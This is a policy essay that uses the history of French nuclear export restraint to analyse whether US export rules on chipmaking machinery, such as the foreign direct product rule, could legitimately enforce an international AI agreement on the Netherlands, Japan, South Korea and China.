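*U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978* (Sarkar 2019) describes Giscard as more committed to non-proliferation than the Gaullists, who saw nuclear exports as a source of income and independence. He preferred that buyers cancel their contracts, because if France cancelled them, the government might have to compensate its own industry and his opponents could accuse him of giving in to the Americans. In October 1976 his foreign minister told President Ford that France wanted its policy to look independent "even though it is coordinated with you".

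The United States also offered rewards. A 1964 directive barred American help for France's nuclear weapons programme, which was independent of NATO. The directive remained in force even though the Nixon administration had secretly begun to give some help. In May 1976 Kissinger advised Ford to make an exception and let an American company sell the programme an advanced computer, partly to encourage French cooperation on exports. According to Choi and Lee, France also wanted help with ballistic missiles. The United States therefore gave some support to a nuclear arsenal outside the treaty in return for restraint in nuclear exports.

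American pressure alone achieved little with France, which defended the sale to Pakistan most firmly in 1976, while Kissinger was campaigning against it. France banned new sales after Chirac left the government. American objections had probably made Giscard take the risk more seriously, but he could not act on it until he controlled his own government.

West Germany, by contrast, joined the NPT in May 1975 and weeks later agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. It kept the contract despite years of American pressure. Sarkar concludes that the United States had more success with France, partly because it had more to offer France and because the French state controlled the nuclear industry. For these exports, a government's policy mattered more than whether it had ratified the treaty.

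### Iraq's Osirak reactor

France's restraint had limits even under Giscard. In November 1975, the month the suppliers finished their guidelines, France signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Iraq. It then sold Iraq a large research reactor, Osirak, which ran on uranium enriched to 93%, enough for a bomb. *Oil for Atoms* (2022) links French reactor sales in the Persian Gulf to France's dependence on imported oil. Iraq was one of France's main oil suppliers.

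France later offered a less enriched fuel, but Iraq refused it. Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, before it started operating, and France did not rebuild it. Iraq still had about 12 kilograms of the French uranium. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash programme to make a weapon from this and Soviet-supplied fuel, but the Gulf War interrupted the work.

France's absence from the NPT does not explain its sale of the Osirak reactor to Iraq. Iraq had joined the treaty and accepted inspection of all its declared nuclear material, so it would have passed the test that Canada proposed. The table compares Osirak with the two reprocessing plants and with the nuclear power station that a French-led group agreed in 1976 to build at Koeberg in South Africa.

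| Buyer and item | Was the buyer in the NPT? | What happened | Would full-scope safeguards have blocked the sale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, reprocessing plant | Yes, from April 1975 | South Korea cancelled in 1976 | No |
| Pakistan, reprocessing plant | No | France withdrew in 1978 | Yes, unless Pakistan opened all its sites |
| Iraq, research reactor | Yes | France delivered it | No |
| South Africa, power station | No, until 1991 | France delivered it | Yes, unless South Africa opened all its sites |

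### What France's absence cost

The weaker rule mattered in South Africa. Inspectors could visit the French-built reactors at Koeberg but not the enrichment plant where South Africa was making uranium for six nuclear weapons. A full-scope rule, which requires inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear sites, would have made South Africa choose between keeping that plant closed to inspectors and buying French reactors.

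In 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union proposed adding full-scope safeguards to the group's guidelines. Most delegations agreed but the French did not, according to a summary of British records, *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023). West Germany also opposed the proposal. France talked of leaving the group, which stopped meeting in 1978. Suppliers had no regular forum when British officials discovered Pakistan's purchases of centrifuge equipment soon afterwards, and the United States had to ask other suppliers to block individual exports.

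The group met again in 1991, after the Gulf War had exposed Iraq's weapons programme. That June, France announced that it would join the NPT (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The suppliers adopted full-scope safeguards in April 1992, and France formally joined the treaty on 3 August. The US government welcomed a commitment made ["in a legally binding manner"](State Department), which France's 1968 promise had not been.

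France's own arsenal gave it less reason to stay out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty than it seems. France would have had to commit to negotiating in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty would not have capped its warheads or banned its tests. France carried out six more tests in 1995 and 1996, after joining.

Waiting for France to ratify would have been worse, because the suppliers would have had no common guidelines with France for seventeen years, and West Germany and Japan might have stayed away too. A British briefing from 1977, summarised in *Pages 9-11 from FCO 66910* (2023), credited the group with bringing France into line with non-proliferation efforts. The talks also produced information. In November 1974, while discussing the planned meeting, a French diplomat gave American officials their first confirmation that France was negotiating the Korean and Pakistani sales.

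### A chip producer in France's position

The Netherlands could stay outside an AI agreement but join a suppliers' group that applies the agreement's export rules. If it joined on France's three conditions, it could veto stricter rules, and ASML could deliver every machine it had already sold. ASML often has about a year's worth of orders waiting, so the exemption for old contracts could allow about another year of deliveries. The agreement's members would do better to set a final delivery date and compensate ASML for cancelled orders.

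A rule like full-scope safeguards would be harder to agree on. In an AI agreement, it might allow chip sales only to countries that open all their large data centres to inspectors. France opposed the nuclear version even though it would not have had to open its own sites, because it was a nuclear-armed state. South Korea would have a more direct reason to oppose the AI version if it stayed outside the agreement, because its own data centres would not meet the condition. The group would have to exempt South Korea or accept a weaker rule for everyone.

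France's nuclear status also made its absence from the NPT easier to tolerate. France already had nuclear weapons and gained from having few nuclear rivals, and the treaty would have changed little inside the country. The MIRI draft would limit training and chip production inside South Korea, so South Korea's absence would leave a much larger gap.

The case is also weak evidence for the foreign direct product rule, because France took part by choice. The United States had no legal authority over SGN's reprocessing technology comparable to its present claim over TSMC's chips. It had some authority over French power reactors, which Framatome built under licence from the American company Westinghouse. But in 1975 Washington decided to relax its control over some of these exports, hoping that France would be more cooperative in London. US officials could make a similar offer to a chip-producing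 country today by exempting its companies from American licensing as long as the country follows the agreement's export rules.

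## Whether US pressure would undermine the agreement's legitimacy

France followed the NPT's export rules by choice, more or less, for over twenty years before it joined. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) gives Dutch, Japanese and Korean companies no such choice, and critics could argue that an AI agreement enforced this way would lack legitimacy. Their argument has three premises:

1. An agreement has authority over a country only if that country consents to it.
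2. If a country's companies obey the United States because it threatens them, the country has not consented.
3. Governments and companies will resist, evade or abandon an agreement that depends on such obedience.

The first two premises are about law and fairness, and the third is a prediction. A US rule could be lawful but unfair, or unfair but still effective for decades, so each premise needs its own assessment.

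### Consent and pressure in treaty law

The first premise is mostly right legally, since Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* protects non-parties from obligations they have not accepted. But the FDPR does not breach this article, because ASML's duty to obey the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) comes from US law, and the Dutch state would have no obligations to the agreement's members.

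A state can also consent without ratifying, because Article 11 allows consent by signature, by an exchange of documents or by any other agreed means. Under Article 35 a non-party can accept a single obligation in writing, so the Netherlands could accept only the agreement's export rules. Article 37 would then normally prevent the parties from changing that obligation without Dutch consent. This would protect the Netherlands from amendments that Washington and Beijing made between themselves, and it would give China a Dutch promise that Washington could not waive alone. The Dutch parliament would usually have to approve, but it can do so tacitly by letting thirty days pass without asking for a debate.

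A country's consent to a treaty can be valid even if another country put heavy pressure on it. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. In 1968 a group of developing countries proposed counting economic and political pressure as force. Western governments objected that the idea was too vague and would let states escape treaties they no longer liked. The conference left economic pressure out of the article and condemned it in a separate declaration (United Nations, 1969). Just Security, an online legal journal, describes the declaration as non-binding and the article as customary law. The article therefore applies to the United States, even though it never ratified the convention.

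The legal standard for valid consent is much lower than the one this objection assumes. If South Korea ratified an AI agreement because BIS threatened to cut off Samsung's spare parts, its ratification would still be legally valid. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while Canada was making a reactor sale conditional on it, and nobody now treats that ratification as void. Opinio Juris' *Bombs for Bargains* (2026) points out that even military pressure is hard to judge, since governments often negotiate under great inequality.

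### Whether the United States may regulate foreign sales

A state can regulate conduct abroad only if it has a recognised connection to that conduct. The table applies the main types of connection to a Dutch company that sells a Dutch-built machine to a Chinese chip plant.

| Ground | What it covers | Does it cover the Dutch sale? |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Conduct inside the country | No, though it covers parts leaving the United States |
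| Nationality | Its own citizens and companies abroad | No, though it covers the company's American staff |
| Effects | Foreign conduct with direct, substantial and foreseeable effects at home | Doubtful, because the harm depends on what others later do with the chips |
| Protective principle | Foreign conduct against the state's security or a few other basic interests, such as its currency | Possibly |
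| Universal concern | Crimes such as piracy and genocide | No |

The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) applies to a machine because of where its technology came from, and none of these grounds for jurisdiction depends on that. European governments raised this objection in the 1982 pipeline dispute. The United States therefore relies mainly on the protective principle, whose usual examples are spying, forging passports and counterfeiting money.

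Some versions of the FDPR fit this principle better than others. The version for AI chips covers products that BIS has listed as dangerous, and international courts rarely question a state's view of its own security. The version for Huawei covers any product made with specified tools. In theory, it could stop a French company from selling Huawei a robot vacuum cleaner, even though BIS does not consider the product dangerous and allows its export almost anywhere else. Critics therefore consider rules based on the item defensible, but think that broad rules based on the buyer violate international law or soon will.

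The critics' second argument is that the United States may not be invoking security in good faith. In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel, ruling on Russian transit restrictions against Ukraine, said that members may largely define their own security interests but may not relabel trade interests as security. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for trade concessions, which the critics take as a sign that the rule had not been essential to security.

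The first argument is stronger than the second. Governments often trade security measures for other benefits, and China's side of the bargain included rare earths used in American missiles. The distinction between items and buyers is also somewhat blurred. A buyer such as Huawei can put ordinary disk drives into AI servers. The December 2024 rule on chipmaking tools lists dangerous items, but it covers some of them because they contain a single ordinary chip.

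An AI agreement would mostly need item-based rules, the safer kind, for AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and the machines that make them. Its sponsors would have to argue that a sale to Brazil or India threatens American security. That is difficult if the worry is military competition with China, but easier if the worry is that anyone might build an AI system that nobody can control. The argument would become more persuasive as more countries endorsed it by ratifying the agreement. It would still be hard to justify treating a Korean company's use of Korean chips in Seoul as conduct against the United States.

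### Where a government or company could sue

Even an ally with a good legal case would struggle to find a court for it.

The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, after Nicaragua sued it for supporting armed rebels. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea may still have a narrower route, because each has a 1950s commerce treaty with the United States that refers disputes over the treaty to the court. Iran used a similar treaty in 2018 to win an interim order against some US sanctions, but the United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty. These commerce treaties also have security exceptions and may not cover sales to China at all. A claim could also fail on the merits, because the court found in the Nicaragua case that cutting aid and imposing a trade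 embargo did not breach the rule against intervening in another state's affairs.

An ally could ask a WTO panel for a ruling, but the United States could suspend that ruling indefinitely by appealing it. The appeals body has not had enough members to hear a case since December 2019 because Washington has blocked appointments. China filed a complaint about the American chip controls in December 2022 and has gained little from it.

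A foreign government generally cannot sue the United States in American courts unless the US consents. A company can argue that BIS has exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, but judges defer heavily to the government on national security. In 2022 a Chinese textile company lost its appeal for an order suspending its Entity List entry, and the court read the act broadly. The same court had earlier compared such claims to a "Hail Mary" pass, meaning they were very unlikely to succeed. An AI agreement would weaken a company's case further, because the act also lets the government control exports to meet international obligations.

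A US export rule can be unlawful even if allies have no legal remedy against it. Without a remedy, they will have to press their objections through politics and trade, where a large economy such as the EU has more weight than South Korea or Taiwan.

### Fairness to the producer states

A lawful rule could still be unfair to countries that lose sales under it and had no part in writing it. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, made this complaint about the MATCH Act, calling "cooperation by force" undesirable, according to Bits&amp;Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*.

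Some governments, however, would rather not make the choice themselves. A minister who would have to defend the loss of Chinese orders in parliament may prefer to say that Washington left no alternative. Japanese officials used CoCom's rules in this way when they turned down a Chinese request. If a government privately welcomes an American rule, threatening its companies does not override its wishes. But other parties cannot rely on a preference that the government denies in public, and its successor may not share it. And no one at home has to answer to voters for the decision. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, a commentary on the MATCH Act, insists that changes to allied export controls require democratic consent.

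The FDPR displaces more democratic decision-making on some subjects than on others. The Dutch government adopted its 2023 export controls by ministerial regulation, so a US rule on exports mainly replaces a Dutch minister's decision. Admitting foreign inspectors or limiting what a company may compute at home would normally need a parliamentary vote, so US pressure is much harder to defend for those measures than for export controls.

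When the US exempts allies that have equivalent controls, those allies regain part of the decision because their own officials and courts apply the rule. But ASML loses much the same sales under Dutch controls as under US ones. Accepting the exemption would amount to consent only if the Dutch government could also influence the list of controlled machines, or could refuse without a penalty.

The best reply to the fairness objection is that the danger is urgent. If a single uncontrolled AI system could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues fear, then a country that supplies equipment to the developer of such a system puts all other countries at risk. On this view, the United States may restrict the export of a lithography machine without its owner's consent, just as a port may quarantine an infected ship without its owner's consent.

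This reply assumes the danger is real, which many governments doubt. Any powerful state could also make the same argument. China, for example, could say that American AI companies endanger the world and withhold rare earths from every toolmaker that supplies them. Urgency also supports temporary measures better than permanent ones. It might justify using the FDPR for the two years a parliament needs to debate a treaty, but hardly for the thirty years after that. It doesn't justify unequal treatment either, such as letting Nvidia sell China chips that contain memory while barring SK Hynix from selling the memory directly.

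A UN Security Council resolution would be faster than ratification and rest on more consent than US export rules. UN members have promised in the Charter to carry out the council's binding decisions. In 2004 the council used Resolution 1540 to order every state to control exports that could help terrorists and other non-state groups get weapons of mass destruction. The United States and China could propose a similar resolution on AI chips, which, if adopted, would bind the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea without ratification. They would need nine of the council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. Some governments complained in 2004 that a small group was legislating for the world, but the producer states would find it harder to object to a resolution than to an American regulation, because they ratified the Charter.

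### Europe's countermeasures

The EU has two laws for countering foreign economic pressure, but its record with them suggests that the third premise overstates how strongly allies would resist.

The older law, the 1996 blocking statute, forbids EU companies and citizens to comply with foreign laws listed in its annex. The annex lists American sanctions on Cuba and Iran but not the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The European Commission could add the EAR unless the European Parliament or the member states objected. ASML would then break EU law if it complied with the EAR and US law if it didn't, though it could ask the Commission for permission to comply.

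The Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq wants the EU to use its blocking statute more, but concedes in *Defending Justice* (2025) that there has been little enforcement and that member states apply it differently. In 2018, after the United States left the nuclear deal with Iran, the EU extended the statute to cover more US sanctions on Iran. Most large European companies pulled out of Iran anyway because they valued the American market more, and EU trade with Iran fell by about three-quarters in two years. In 2021 the EU's highest court confirmed that the statute bars companies from complying with the sanctions it covers, even when no American official has ordered them to. The court also told national courts to consider how much a company would lose by breaching the sanctions.

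The statute has worked better as a negotiating threat. The EU adopted it while challenging the American law on Cuba at the WTO. The two sides settled in 1998, and American presidents kept the most disputed part of the law suspended until 2019.

The EU has a new reason to use the statute. On 9 October 2026 the United States put the International Criminal Court in The Hague on its sanctions list, and Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) urged the Commission to respond by activating the statute. The sanctions have a six-month wind-down period, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026). A month after the listing, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called the statute a last resort, and the Commission gave no date for using it, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). If the EU hesitates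 to protect a court it has long supported, it would probably hesitate even more to make ASML defy BIS.

The newer law, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, has been in force since December 2023. It lets the EU retaliate against a country that uses or threatens trade measures to change the policy of the EU or one of its members. Responses can include tariffs and limits on services, investment and public contracts. The purpose of the foreign measure matters more than the damage it does. Even a licensing delay can count if a country clearly means it to force a policy change, according to the German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Anti Coercion Instrument*. The MATCH Act seems to fit this description closely.

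Under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, the Commission first examines the case. A qualified majority of governments, meaning at least 15 of the 27 members with at least 65% of the EU's population, must then agree that coercion has taken place. The EU then negotiates before it retaliates. The law firm Houthoff, in an undated note called *The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument*, describes the process as lengthy and the instrument as unused.

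Governments have little reason to start a trade war over harm done only to others. The Global Trade Policy Observatory's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion* counted 27 publicly documented cases of economic coercion against EU members since 2016. The broadest case affected seven members, fewer than half of the 15 needed. Five governments publicly backed the Netherlands over the MATCH Act, making six including the Dutch.

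In January 2026, President Trump threatened eight European countries with tariffs because they resisted an American takeover of Greenland. Bruegel's *The end of the Turnberry truce* (2026) said it was hard to imagine a clearer case of economic coercion in breach of international law. Yet most EU members were sceptical about using the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, according to PBS's *What you need to know about the EU's 'trade bazooka'* (2026). Trump dropped the threat before they had to decide.

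European governments may be becoming more willing to resist trade pressure. In October 2026 France and Germany called for a rapid-response measure against countries that use trade as a weapon, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026). Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, reply that the existing instrument is powerful enough but the will to use it is missing. The law firm Steptoe, in *The EU's upcoming tech sovereignty regulations could further disrupt US-EU trade negotiations*, suggests that the EU could even stop shipments of ASML's machines. This would be the strongest response to US rules on chips, but ASML would lose some of its best customers, so the Dutch government might be the first to oppose it.

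The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument gives the United States a reason to seek broad support first. When the EU decides whether a measure is coercive, it must consider whether the other country is acting on an internationally recognised concern and whether it first tried in good faith to negotiate a settlement. Washington would do poorly on both counts if it simply announced new rules, and much better if dozens of countries had ratified an AI agreement and it had spent a year negotiating with the Dutch government.

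### Whether companies and countries move away

Allies could also respond by gradually reducing their dependence on the United States, which would do more lasting damage than a trade dispute. In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain where this dependence comes from. Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because everyone gains from using the same bank messaging system or the same suppliers. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

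"Weaponized Interdependence" uses SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, as its main example. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money. In 2012, after members of Congress threatened SWIFT with sanctions, it disconnected Iranian banks under an EU order. With chips, the United States can cut off a factory's parts (a strong chokepoint) but does not see what the factory produces (a weak panopticon).

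Farrell and Newman expect states to respond by trying to build networks that avoid the hub. The states' success seems to depend on how much a substitute costs and how badly they need one.

- Britain, France and Germany set up a company called INSTEX in 2019 so that European companies could trade with Iran without American banks. It completed one transaction, for medical supplies, and closed in 2023.

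- In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites to its stricter list of arms exports. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space responded with a satellite that it advertised as free of restricted American parts, and sold several to customers who launched them on Chinese rockets. It later emerged that an American supplier had misclassified some of the components, and Thales dropped the product. American manufacturers had lost market share in the meantime, and the US government eased the controls on most commercial satellites in 2014.

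- China has gone furthest, because the United States has actually cut it off. In December 2025 it introduced a rule that its chip plants should buy at least half of their equipment from Chinese suppliers, with the end of the decade as the target. CSIS puts domestic production of lithography machines at only about 1% of China's needs.

Bauer and Pandya, in *Time to Rethink Export Controls for Strengthened US-EU Cooperation*, predict that unilateral controls will push foreign chip companies to replace American components, but they offer little data. The cases above suggest that allies complain loudly but are slow to replace American technology, and sometimes fail to. An agreement that depended on the FDPR would probably survive its first years, though the third premise might suggest otherwise. The danger is greater over decades, particularly if Washington also used the rule in unrelated disputes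 and gave allied companies more reasons to escape it.

Governments can also move closer to the United States while objecting to its methods. The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, according to the *EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the chip industry's trade association. The Dutch government has continued to oppose the MATCH Act since joining.

### What other parties would accept

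Countries that make no chips would also have to decide whether to trust American control over the countries that do. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American AI company, to suspend access to its most advanced models for users outside the United States, and Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks (Casteels 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*). A government in India or Brazil could reasonably worry that its supply of permitted chips would also depend on changes in US policy. Most developing countries already vote for UN resolutions that condemn unilateral economic pressure.

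China's opinion matters most because it would be giving up the most. American negotiators could assure it that US law stops ASML, Tokyo Electron and SK Hynix from supplying countries outside the agreement. Chinese officials watched Huawei lose TSMC as a supplier within four months, so they would have little doubt that Washington can enforce this, but they would distrust how it would use the power. Washington could let a friendly country buy chips, or turn the same rules on China after China had moved its own chips to monitored sites. Chinese officials would therefore see American control over these companies as leverage against China at least as much as an assurance.

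Beijing has also condemned the legal theory behind the FDPR for years. *Dutch lobbying against MATCH Act shows pushback on US long-arm jurisdiction* (Chu 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, cites a Chinese analyst who calls the bill bullying and urges the EU to resist it together. Since 2021, China's commerce ministry has been able to forbid companies from complying with foreign laws it considers unjustified. According to CSIS, China combined its export controls and anti-sanctions rules in April 2026 into a single framework for protecting its supply chains. Signing a treaty endorsing the FDPR would embarrass Chinese leaders.

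The treaty could require each party to keep its technology away from undeclared buyers and let national law determine how, without mentioning US export rules. China could then apply its own rules on rare earths for the same purpose. It might welcome this, because the treaty would give those rules some of the legitimacy they now lack. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers would be worse off, because they could need both an American and a Chinese licence for the same machine.

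China would probably accept the FDPR as a way for the United States to keep a treaty promise to refuse prohibited sales, but not as a replacement for that promise. It would have good reason to ask the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea for written commitments under Article 35 that would remain in force if a later American president abandoned the FDPR. These three producer states might agree to that more readily than to full membership, since they would be promising only to control exports and could negotiate the terms themselves.
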